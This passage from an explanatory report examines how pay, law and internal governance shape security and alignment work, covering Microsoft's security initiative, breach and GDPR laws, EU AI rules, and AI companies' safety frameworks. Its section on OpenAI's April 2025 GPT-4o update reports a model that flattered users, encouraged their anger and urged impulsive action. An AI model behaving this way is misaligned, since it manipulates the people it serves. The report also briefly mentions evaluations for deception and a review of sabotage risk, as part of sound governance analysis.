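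Nadella's stock award was much larger, with a target value of $50 million, and depended on revenue growth and returns to shareholders. Security therefore directly determined a little over 1% of his target pay. A serious breach could also hurt sales and the share price, but so could a late product. His pay fell to $90.6 million the following year, and *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026) attributed the fall to weaker Xbox revenue.

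The 12 months to June 2024, the year before security had its own category, included the Russian break-in and the review board's report. Microsoft told shareholders that its directors had still scored Nadella's operational performance at about 152% of target, and that he was in line for a bonus of $10.66 million. He asked them to pay him less because of security, and they cut the bonus to $5.2 million. The cut was about five times the value of the entire security component of his next bonus.

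### Effort, protection and results

Microsoft has moved people onto security work. Its *Securing our future* (April 2025) put the effort so far at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. That is about 31,000 years of work, compared with roughly 1,400 for the Windows halt of 2002 by the same calculation. In a February press release, Microsoft (2026) gave a figure of 35,000 engineers.

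Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* disputes Microsoft's claim that its Secure Future Initiative (SFI) is the largest security effort in history, because the company did not stop developing its core products as it had in 2002. SFI looks far larger than the 2002 effort by hours worked. But Thurrott has a point about priorities, since a company that keeps building features while adding security staff hasn't had to choose between features and security.

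According to Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three of the programme's objectives had reached their target by July 2026, three were close, and twelve had made significant progress. Most of the figures below come from Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), a summary of that report.

| What Microsoft reports | What it measures |
|---|---|
| The equivalent of 34,000 engineers for 11 months | Effort |
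| More than 99% of full-time staff completed compulsory training | Activity |
| More than 550,000 serious vulnerabilities fixed in open-source components | Work completed |
| 732,000 resources no longer open to the public | Protection in place |
| Phishing-resistant login for 99.97% of user and device pairs | Protection in place |

The last two rows are the most informative because they describe what an attacker would face. A stolen password is much less useful if staff can't log in with a password alone. But this protection would not have stopped the 2023 break-in, when the attackers made their own login tokens. The 2024 plan also included goals that address that attack more directly, such as replacing signing keys quickly and automatically and storing them in special hardware.

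The summary includes no figures for break-ins, customers affected or the time Microsoft takes to notice an intruder. Major break-ins are so rare that a count of them would be hard to interpret. If a company suffers one every two years on average, it has a 37% chance (*e*⁻¹) of getting through any two years without one, even if nothing has improved. Microsoft could also publish measures that produce data more often, such as how long intruders stayed unnoticed, how often a customer noticed them first, and how far hired attackers got in regular tests.

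Microsoft changed bonuses, staff reviews, default settings, executive meetings and the number of people working on security at about the same time, so even good outcome figures would not isolate the effect of pay. The new staff and defaults could have produced much of any improvement without the bonuses.

### People work towards the number

When a reward depends on a number, people may improve the number and neglect what it was meant to measure. This could easily happen with the issue-density bonus. Rass and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Dejonckheere and colleagues, who concluded that game-like rewards for answering surveys may bring in more data but lower its quality. AI companies face a similar risk if they reward staff for a model's score on a safety evaluation.

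Tying pay to measures can reward the wrong thing even when nobody cheats. Microsoft's directors supported Nadella's 140% security score partly by citing the 34,000 engineers working on security. That figure measures effort rather than results. If half as many people had achieved the same improvement, the company would have done better, but the figure would have looked less impressive.

One remedy is to have an outsider check the results. ITPro's *Microsoft was slammed for its lax cyber security practices* reports that an independent third party would review executives' security performance before Microsoft paid their bonuses. Interviews by Assal and colleagues suggest that outside audits can influence developers when their company needs to pass the audits to be certified. An auditor can catch false figures, but is less useful when the figures are accurate and measure the wrong thing. To detect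 that problem, a company needs a second measure that doesn't affect anyone's pay. For instance, it could reward teams for scanner results and hire penetration testers to check whether the teams with the best scores also write the software that is hardest to attack.

### Rewards may weaken other motives

Paying developers who already care about security could make it feel like one more target, and they might do less security work once the payments stop. The best-known evidence is a 1999 meta-analysis of 128 experiments by Deci, Koestner and Ryan. In a typical experiment, some people were rewarded for working on a puzzle and others were not. The researchers then left them alone with the puzzle and other things to do. Those who had expected a reward for doing the task, finishing it or doing it well tended to spend less of this time on the puzzle, by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, while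 those who had been praised tended to spend more.

These experiments used tasks that people already found interesting. Many developers find going through scanner warnings tedious, so they may have little enthusiasm to lose if they are rewarded for it. Engineers also already work for pay, and most employers don't plan to withdraw rewards soon after introducing them. The risk of reducing enthusiasm seems greater for the few people on a team who already raise security problems unprompted. Praise from colleagues may suit them better than a bonus for each problem they report.

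The students' results don't settle whether the security bonus damaged their motivation. Their code had fewer issues per line than the control group's, which suggests that any damage wasn't severe. But the usual worry is about what people do after the reward ends, and the study didn't follow the students beyond the course.

### Whose fix was it?

Promotions and bonuses usually go to individuals, but it's hard to say who made a piece of software safer. Rass and colleagues explain that several developers may work on a fix that only one of them uploads. Some projects also combine many small changes into one before adding it to the shared code, which can erase the record of who wrote what.

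In earlier work, Rass and Pinzger proposed dividing a reward by the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each person adds over every order in which people could have joined the work. Suppose one developer alone would earn the team 4 points, a second alone would earn nothing, and together they earn 10. The first adds 4 points when joining first and 10 when joining second, so their share is the average, 7. The second adds nothing when joining first and 6 when joining second, so their share is 3. The method meets a formal definition of fairness, but it requires knowing what each developer would have achieved without the other, which a project's history rarely shows.

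Rass and colleagues therefore gave every member of a team the same bonus in their experiment, to avoid rivalry within teams. They point out that a member who wanted to game the measure would need the others to cooperate or at least not object.

The usual objection to team rewards is that some members let others do the work. How serious this is depends on how the employer pays the reward. In the experiment, each student received the team's full bonus, so a student who fixed everything alone still gained up to 10 points a sprint. If a company divided a fixed sum equally among six engineers, an engineer who did all the work would receive only a sixth of the money.

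Under one principle in the earlier proposal, someone who repairs a library shared by several applications would earn a reward from each of them. This would suit people who build safe defaults. An engineer who added the lockout for wrong guesses to a login component used by ten products would get credit ten times, even if those products' teams never noticed the change. But a scanner would not flag the missing lockout, so somebody would still have to add it to the list of things that count.

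## Does legal liability reach the engineer's task list?

If a law made leaving out the lockout expensive enough, the company might build it even though no scanner checks for it. Legal duties reach engineers' task lists, but their measured effects on security work have been small. After California began requiring companies to disclose data breaches, firms based there ran web server software about ten days newer than they would have otherwise. Europe's privacy law seems to have had a larger effect, cutting the data that firms stored by about a quarter. The EU's newest software security laws are too recent for anyone to have measured their effects.

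### From a law to a task

Suppose a law makes companies compensate customers when attackers break into accounts by guessing passwords. Before the login team builds a defence, the directors have to see this as a serious risk and set aside money to reduce it. Someone then has to write a requirement for that money to fund, such as "accounts lock after ten wrong guesses", and the product owner has to put the task ahead of what customers are asking for.

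A company that considers only its own costs will pay for the lock if

*d* × *q* × *F* > *c*,

where *d* is how much the lock lowers the yearly chance of a break-in, *q* is the chance that the company has to pay after a break-in, *F* is the payment and *c* is the yearly cost of the lock. In an invented example, the lock costs €4,000 a year and lowers the chance of a break-in from 3% to 1%, and the payment is €1 million. If the company expects to pay after half of all break-ins, the lock saves it 0.02 × 0.5 × €1 million = €10,000 a year. If it expects to pay after only one in ten, the lock saves €2,000 and isn't worth building. A large penalty therefore changes little if directors doubt that they will ever pay it.

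Companies often have reason to doubt that a data breach will hurt them financially. Victims may struggle to win compensation because, as *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (2024) points out, monetary damage can be difficult to prove. Customers may not punish the company either. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) examined revenue at 302 stores of a US retailer around the time it disclosed a large breach, and found no sign of a fall. The study covers only one retailer and leaves out legal costs, but its result matters because disclosure laws rely heavily on companies' fear of losing customers.

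Directors can also prepare to pay for a breach instead of preventing one. *Data breaches and corporate liquidity management* found that US companies held more cash after their states passed disclosure laws. Holding cash is a sensible response to a new risk, but it creates no work for engineers. Some companies probably both saved cash and worked on prevention, since *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* found that firms also became more likely to invest more in cybersecurity.

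### What moves senior managers

For *Secure coding in organisations*, Ryan (2024) interviewed 21 people about what makes senior managers take secure code seriously. Eight were current or former ordinary developers, six were senior engineers, two were consultant developers, three were senior managers and two were management consultants. Most worked in the US or Ireland. Thirteen had volunteered through the worldwide survey described earlier, and the other eight were contacts of the researchers. The chapter's title, "Money. Or Jail Time.", comes from one interviewee's answer.

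Ryan reports universal agreement that laws and standards requiring software security make senior managers more likely to pay for it. A manager who inspects companies before takeovers said regulation was a big driver wherever security was really well run, and singled out the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The manager thought fines could reach 5% of worldwide revenue, but the maximum is 4% or €20 million, whichever is higher.

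One developer compared insecure software to warehouses without fire escapes. Owners started building fire escapes when regulation and insurance made going without them more expensive. In this developer's view, breaches still cost software companies too little, because a company can pay for a year of credit monitoring for its customers and leave the underlying problem unfixed.

Managers also responded to customers' expectations and to security breaches at other companies. After one breach, a managing director who had been hard to interest in security walked over to a developer's desk and asked, "Could that happen to us?" Attacks on the interviewees' own companies tended to lead to better defences around the network rather than safer code.

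The interviews also show how legal pressure can fail. One consultant said that a rich executive can just resign when something goes wrong. Another interviewee had seen fear of regulators recede at companies that were running out of money. This makes sense, because a company about to fail has little left to lose to a fine. One organisation took careful precautions to protect the identities behind sensitive data, and auditors checked those precautions. But at top management's request, staff also kept the same information in a secret spreadsheet on the network so that secretaries could process it easily.

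Another developer worried that if websites needed the kind of certification that aircraft do, a company could lose all its customers to a competitor from an unregulated country while it did the paperwork. Ryan accepts that strict rules could stifle innovation but considers stronger obligations essential, because companies can currently profit from releasing insecure software.

These interviews show what people in the industry believe about senior managers, and only three of the interviewees were senior managers. People who volunteer to talk about secure coding may also be unusually keen on a law that would make their bosses listen. Data on what companies did after earlier laws are a better test.

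### Did breach laws get servers updated?

California passed the first US breach-notification law in 2002, and every other state had followed by 2018. These laws require companies to tell people when someone gains unauthorised access to their personal data. They mostly let companies decide how to prevent that access.

Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment*, studied regular updates to web server software, which engineers can easily put off. The updates remove vulnerabilities, but installing them can take a website offline or force the company to rewrite old pages. The Internet Archive, a non-profit that saves copies of websites, records which version of the software each site runs. Murciano-Goroff used these records to follow 213,810 companies and compare those based in California with those elsewhere, before and after California's disclosure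 law.

The law led Californian companies to use software that was 1.8% to 2.8% newer. Another estimate in the same paper is 1.7%, or about ten days, which is a small improvement because it implies that the typical software was about 19 months old. Companies with the most popular websites moved to software about a month newer. The true effect could be larger, because companies based elsewhere also had to comply if they had Californian customers, so the law covered part of the comparison group too.

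Companies may respond more when a law favours a particular measure. Many states don't require a company to notify anyone if the lost data was encrypted, meaning unreadable without a key. Murciano-Goroff cites Miller and Tucker's finding that firms invested more in encryption in states with this exemption. "Encrypt the customer database" is a clear task that a manager can assign and check. However, encryption does more to limit the harm from a breach than to prevent one.

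It is less clear whether the laws reduced breaches. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) used the different dates on which states passed their laws to estimate the effect from 2005 to 2019. It found no fall in the number of breaches or of records exposed, even in states that let victims sue over late notification. However, these laws bring more breaches to light, which could hide a real fall, and research that follows individual firms has found fewer breaches after the laws.

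The laws may have protected people in another way. Romanosky and colleagues found that identity theft fell by an average of 6.1%. Vaaler and Greenwood also found a fall in the scale of identity theft up to 2010, but no significant change over the whole period. Such a fall doesn't require any engineering, since customers who hear about a breach can watch their accounts more closely.

Heavier penalties wouldn't necessarily make disclosure laws work better, because they give companies a reason to hide breaches. Murciano-Goroff reports Sullivan and Maniff's finding that these laws reduced identity theft more in states that capped the civil penalty for a breach. A company that knows the maximum penalty may warn its customers sooner, but the cap also gives it less reason to prevent the breach. A moderate penalty for being breached and a severe one for hiding it could help.

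### What the GDPR changed in practice

Since May 2018, the GDPR has required companies to go beyond disclosure by protecting personal data, keeping records of how they use it and deleting it when people ask. Companies that don't comply face fines.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of records from a global cloud company, which rents out storage and computing power, to compare firms that operated only within the EU with similar firms in the US. Two years after the law took effect, the EU firms stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing power than the comparison suggests they would have without it.

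This is a far bigger change than the one in web servers. It can improve security without anyone writing safer code, because attackers can't steal data that a company hasn't kept. However, some of the missing data would have been useful. The researchers checked whether firms had just moved their data to another cloud company or responded to different prices, and neither seemed to explain the result. They couldn't see which data the firms had given up.

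There is also direct evidence that the law reaches engineers' task lists. *An Exploratory Mixed-Methods Study on General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) Compliance* (Franke, Brantly and colleagues, 2024) found 15,731 proposed code changes mentioning the GDPR across 6,513 open-source projects. The typical one added 57 lines of code, compared with 19 for other changes in the same projects, though the researchers rate the overall differences as small. The law reached these projects even though open-source licences usually disclaim legal responsibility.

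Searching for "GDPR" doesn't show whether a change protected anyone. One developer said the aim was to "avoid lawsuits by mentioning cookies thing". In the accompanying survey, 41 of 56 developers said the law had affected how they work, and most of those who gave an opinion of it were negative. One called the legal consultation "mostly a box ticking exercise". Another said companies used to treat data protection as an afterthought or even "an outright joke", but now at least think about it. Both could be right, since even a box-ticking exercise makes companies consider data protection.

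### Who bears the cost

Demirer and colleagues estimate that the GDPR raised the cost of using data by 22% on average. Because data is a small part of what firms spend, their total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%, with software firms at the top of that range. The cost of data rose less for larger firms. This supports the complaint that regulation favours big companies, which can spread the cost of a legal team over many products. One developer in Franke's survey said that open-source projects can't afford to support their maintainers, let alone pay lawyers.

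Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) give a much more alarming estimate for new products. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, they studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and concluded that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. NBER's research summary, *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, adds that users benefited because apps became less intrusive.

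Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google was clearing outdated and low-quality apps from its store at the time. The number of apps began to drop sharply more than a month before the GDPR took effect, and Apple's store had no similar fall. Google had also improved its checks on new apps and changed how its store recommends apps, which could explain part of the fall in new apps. This is a strong objection to the estimate that a third of apps left because of the GDPR. The law may still have discouraged some small developers, as extra costs usually do, but nobody can estimate the size of that effect from Google's store alone.

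### Software security law in December 2026

Several newer laws apply more directly to the software itself.

| Rule | Position in early December 2026 | Work it could create for engineers |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | In force since 11 September 2026 | Detecting attacks and reporting them within 24 hours |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, main requirements | Apply from 11 December 2027 | Secure design, updates and repair of vulnerabilities |
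| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 | Security updates and evidence of testing |
| US federal software attestation | No longer a government-wide requirement | Depends on which agency is buying |

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products sold in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, and a full notification within 72 hours. It must then send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due within a month.

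To meet these deadlines, a company needs a way to detect attacks and someone on call who knows the rule. The law firm Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026) notes that companies previously shared such information mainly by choice, and that the duty to report may increase the pressure to fix the flaws.

The reporting duty covers old products, including those a manufacturer no longer supports. But Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, says the duty depends on what the manufacturer knows, and companies don't have to search their old products for problems. A company that doesn't look will have less to report, but the risk of deliberate ignorance is limited because customers and outside researchers also notice attacks and can tell the manufacturer.

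*Effects of the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) on Industrial Equipment Manufacturing Companies* (2025) surveyed manufacturers before any of the Act's duties applied, so their answers are predictions. Most leaned towards thinking the Act would improve their products' security, while a few expected no real improvement.

The Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It replaces a 1985 directive and, as Covington (2025) explains, explicitly covers software, including AI. Victims can claim for injury, damage to property and damage to data, according to EU Reporter's *New liability rules for victims to seek compensation for damages* (2024). The law firm Reed Smith adds that a failure to provide security updates can count as a defect, and that companies can't use a contract to exclude their liability.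 Software companies have long relied on such contract terms to avoid paying. Only individuals can claim under the directive, not business customers.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and Jones Day notes that it applies only to products placed on the market after that date, so no court can have ruled under it yet. Companies have had two years' notice and may already have changed how they work, but no one has measured whether they did.

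The US has moved in the other direction. From 2022 the federal government asked its software suppliers to sign a form stating that they followed certain secure development practices. This was stronger than the voluntary pledge described earlier, because a company that lied to the government could face penalties. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the general requirement and left agencies to decide what assurance they need.

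The best-known US attempt to hold a security executive personally responsible also failed. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, sued the software company SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in SolarWinds' software, and the SEC alleged that the company had misled investors about its security. A judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024 (Parker Poe, *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action*, 2025).

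On 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped its remaining claims and gave up the right to bring them again. SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) states that the decision "does not necessarily reflect the Commission’s position on any other case". Before this outcome, Ryan had called the charges a worrying precedent for senior managers, who presumably have less reason to worry now. Even an SEC victory might have done little to improve the code, because the case was about what SolarWinds told investors. Other companies could have lowered their legal risk by describing their security more modestly.

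### What the law asks of AI developers

AI laws come closer to specifying engineering tasks. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, to reduce serious risks, and to report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these requirements since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict the model or order it off the market, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

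In the US, the main duties come from state law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model, and to notify the state of critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act is due to add similar duties in January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

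For a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million, while California's would be $1 million per violation, or 0.01% of that revenue. Delaying a major release over California's law would be hard to justify based on the expected fine alone, though a company might still worry about its reputation or a lawsuit. The European Commission's power to keep a model off the market could matter more than any fine, because it could block the release that the company is under pressure to ship quickly.

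A duty to evaluate a model is also easier to turn into a task than a general duty to be careful, as the encryption exemption was. A company could give an ML engineer a month to build a better test for deception, or its legal department could ask the engineer for two paragraphs about an existing test. Either might satisfy the same clause, depending on how closely the regulator looks.

No study has yet measured how these laws affect engineers' work. The method used to study California's breach law would be hard to repeat because only a few companies build the most capable models, and nearly all of them sell in both Europe and California, leaving almost no comparison group. Internal company records would help more, such as the hours spent on evaluations before and after a legal duty took effect, and how often an evaluation result changed or delayed a release.

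## What decides how much alignment work AI companies do?

How much alignment work AI companies do seems to depend mainly on the leaders who allocate computing power and approve releases, and on how much pressure those leaders face from rivals. A lack of concern among researchers explains less. In three surveys since 2019, about 70% of ML researchers wanted AI safety to have higher priority. Yet in one week of 2026, Anthropic used only about 6% of its research computing power for safety.

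### Do ML researchers care about safety?

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 68% of AI and ML researchers thought AI safety, broadly defined, should have higher priority. In surveys by the research group AI Impacts, the share of respondents who said society should give AI safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022 and about 70% in 2023. The 2023 figure comes from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (Grace, Sandkühler et al., *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

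A larger survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), seems to point the other way. It analysed answers that 4,260 researchers gave in mid-2024. Only 4.0% of responses to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" concerned alignment and control, and 3.4% concerned existential risk. The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6%.

The two surveys asked different questions, so their results are compatible, and someone whose biggest worry is fake news may still want more alignment work. Both surveys have weaknesses. O'Donovan and colleagues' survey had a response rate of 7.6%, and 77% of its respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers suspect AI Impacts of framing its questions to suit funders who worry about human extinction.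 That criticism applies more to the survey's questions about extinction than to the one about priorities.

Some researchers may know little about AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with the subject were also the least concerned. Teaching might change some minds, although people who are already worried probably read more about safety, which could partly explain the finding.

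Many employees at the leading companies are openly worried. In July 2026 more than 1,200 of them signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. The total later passed 1,300. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. Nearly half of the first 1,134 worked at Anthropic, and people who sign such statements aren't typical, so the list of signatories can't show what the average engineer thinks. AIWI has announced an anonymous survey of staff at six AI companies, which might show this.

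### How much of the research is about safety?

The 6% figure, which the economist Gan (2026) cites in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, is Anthropic's own estimate, based on best-effort labels for a single week. It understates the staff time involved, because designing a test or reading a model's answers can take many hours but little computing power.

Counting publications gives a higher share. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that 20% of companies' generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 (255 of 1,272) concerned safety and reliability, compared with 14% for universities. But companies choose what to publish, so these shares may not match the shares of work they do. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a blog post, used an AI model to sort the titles of 378 publications and found the safety share falling at Anthropic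 and rising at OpenAI. Its author acknowledges that Anthropic may be doing as much safety research as before while its product teams publish more.

Staff numbers would help, but few companies release them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) asked companies how many people work full-time on technical safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams without giving numbers, while the Chinese company Z.ai answered "10+".

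Little academic work deals with the dangers that most alarm the statement's signatories. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025. Most were about looking inside models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave. Only 28 papers (1.3%) covered deception, control of misbehaving models, tests for dangerous abilities, or biological risks. AI companies publish much of their work on these subjects outside the conferences such counts cover, so the true share is probably higher.

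None of this strictly contradicts the surveys, because researchers who want "more" safety research might be satisfied with 8% instead of 6%. Some want far more. In a 2024 article cited by Gan, Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Either way, a company could do considerably more alignment work without first persuading its researchers that the work matters.

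### What stops people whose job is to raise concerns

For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people who worked on ethics in technology companies. According to them, their companies mostly reacted to outside pressure, such as bad publicity, and rarely made anyone accountable for ethical problems. Some did the ethics work on top of their official jobs. The interviewees wanted their companies to look for problems earlier and to include responsibility in the goals by which they judge staff. Some also wanted the power to stop a launch.

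In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues describe similar obstacles. Ethics staff struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and ethics was hard to measure with the metrics those companies used to set goals. The staff relied on good relationships with product teams and lost those relationships whenever the company reorganised. Raising a problem was also personally risky, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds.

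Software engineers face some of the same limits. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21 for *It's about power*. Participants' concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Insecure personal circumstances and their employers' incentives limited what they could do, and even relatively powerful engineers often couldn't get their concerns resolved. Widder and colleagues conclude that helping engineers notice ethical problems is not enough unless they also gain the power to act, preferably together.

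All three studies rely on people's accounts of their own workplaces, and people with frustrating experiences may be more willing to talk. Most of the concerns were about issues such as fairness, privacy and military use rather than alignment. The largest AI companies also have dedicated alignment teams, whose members don't need a product manager's permission to spend time on alignment. But they need computing power, which their colleagues also want. Gan notes that Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool", which it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use.

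### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It tried to settle the competition for computing power in advance by promising the team, over four years, 20% of what it had secured so far.

The words "so far" made the promise smaller than it sounded. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by that date. The team would be due 20 units in total, which would be only 2% of the company's computing power if that later grew to 1,000 units.

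Less than a year later, Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team. About half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had never kept its promise and that its leaders repeatedly refused requests for chips, although the team never came close to using 20%. One person said that OpenAI had not made clear whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% in each. Quartz repeated these claims and received no immediate comment from OpenAI.

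Part of this account comes from Leike, who wrote publicly when he left that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. The claim that the team never came close to 20% rests on the unnamed sources, who may have had a grievance. But OpenAI could have answered it by publishing the figures, and doesn't seem to have.

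The promise had no yearly schedule, and no outsider checked whether it was kept. The leaders who had made it also decided on each request for chips, and every chip they granted was unavailable for product or capability work. The arrangement was weak even if everyone involved was sincere in July 2023.

*OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI later broke up another safety group and moved its six or seven members to other parts of the company. A spokesperson called this routine and said the members were doing similar work. The work may well have continued, since OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it had multiple teams focused mainly on technical safety. Still, Ali and colleagues' interviewees found that this kind of reshuffle cut them off from the contacts they relied on.

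### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It praised them excessively, encouraged their anger and doubts, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company gives an unusually frank account of the decision to release it.

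OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. People tend to like agreement, so OpenAI thinks this weakened the main training signal, which had kept flattery in check. Before the release, the company had the following evidence.

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally good |
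| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| Release test for sycophancy | None existed |

OpenAI released an update that had good numbers even though a few testers felt uneasy about it, and later described this as "the wrong call". The numbers measured whether users were pleased, and flattery pleases people, but none of them captured what the testers had noticed.

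OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But several employees later told the New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the new version too eager to validate users and had set up an internal channel to discuss sycophancy (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*). If the employees are right, the problem lay more in a rule of thumb that gave user numbers more weight than expert judgement than in a failure to notice.

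After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would formally approve a model's behaviour before each launch. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block the launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the user trials looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, let some volunteers try models earlier, and publicly explain even small updates.

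In later launches, OpenAI kept the promise that is easiest to check. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the new standard model, where lower is better. A week later, it made GPT-5 friendlier after complaints that it was too formal, and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Many users had also missed GPT-4o, which OpenAI had quickly restored for paying customers despite its worse score.

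It is much harder to tell whether OpenAI would now block a popular update because its testers objected. The public usually doesn't learn about blocked launches, and the pressure to please users has continued. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

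OpenAI showed that it could reverse a mistake quickly. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute, it cited the withdrawal as an example of its ability to roll back a model worldwide.

### Safety frameworks as release gates

AI companies have set their own conditions for releasing models that could pose the most serious dangers, in documents they call safety frameworks. A framework identifies a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets the level of that ability at which a model needs extra protection. The company tests each new model and must add safeguards before release if the model has reached that level or the company can't rule it out.

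These gates have affected launches. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic technical knowledge make such weapons, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which could find and exploit software vulnerabilities without human guidance. In both cases the company limited how people could use the model but did not stop developing more capable ones.

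Frameworks are weaker on who decides whether a release goes ahead. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, but the Future of Life Institute notes that the company's leaders can overrule the group. At Google DeepMind, the institute found it unclear which internal body could halt a release independently of the executives. As with the weaker software gates, the people under pressure to release can also waive the requirements.

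When OpenAI changed its legal structure, the attorneys general of California and Delaware imposed an additional duty on its directors to consider only the company's mission in decisions about safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), which monitors the arrangement, considers this the most important of 20 concessions. A director who takes the duty seriously could block a profitable release, but the directors would first have to learn that a decision was needed.

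Companies expanded their frameworks in 2025 and 2026, but also made some of the promises in them easier to escape.

| Company | What it added | What it weakened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Clearer categories of dangerous ability | It may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind (2025–26) | Coverage of manipulation, misaligned models and use inside the company | Its pledge to pause |
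| Anthropic (February 2026) | Regular public reports on the risks from its models | Its pledge to pause on its own |
| Meta (2026) | More detail on identifying risks, including loss of control | Its pledge to pause |

The Future of Life Institute says all four companies have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, in some cases by making the pledges depend on what competitors do. The institute campaigns for slower AI development, so it has reason to judge such changes harshly. Its seven expert reviewers gave no company an overall grade above C+.

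Anthropic's change drew the most criticism because its original policy had been the clearest. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, summarised that policy as a promise to stop building models the company couldn't control. Her colleague Heidy Khlaaf called the revision an announcement that Anthropic was "open for business". Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could become less safe. That argument may be correct, but following it means the company no longer has to stop when rivals are moving fast.

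### What an outside reviewer found

Anthropic's new risk reports let outsiders see how the company reaches its conclusions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of the company's risk assessments and sometimes sees material the public doesn't. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the second. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR also thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

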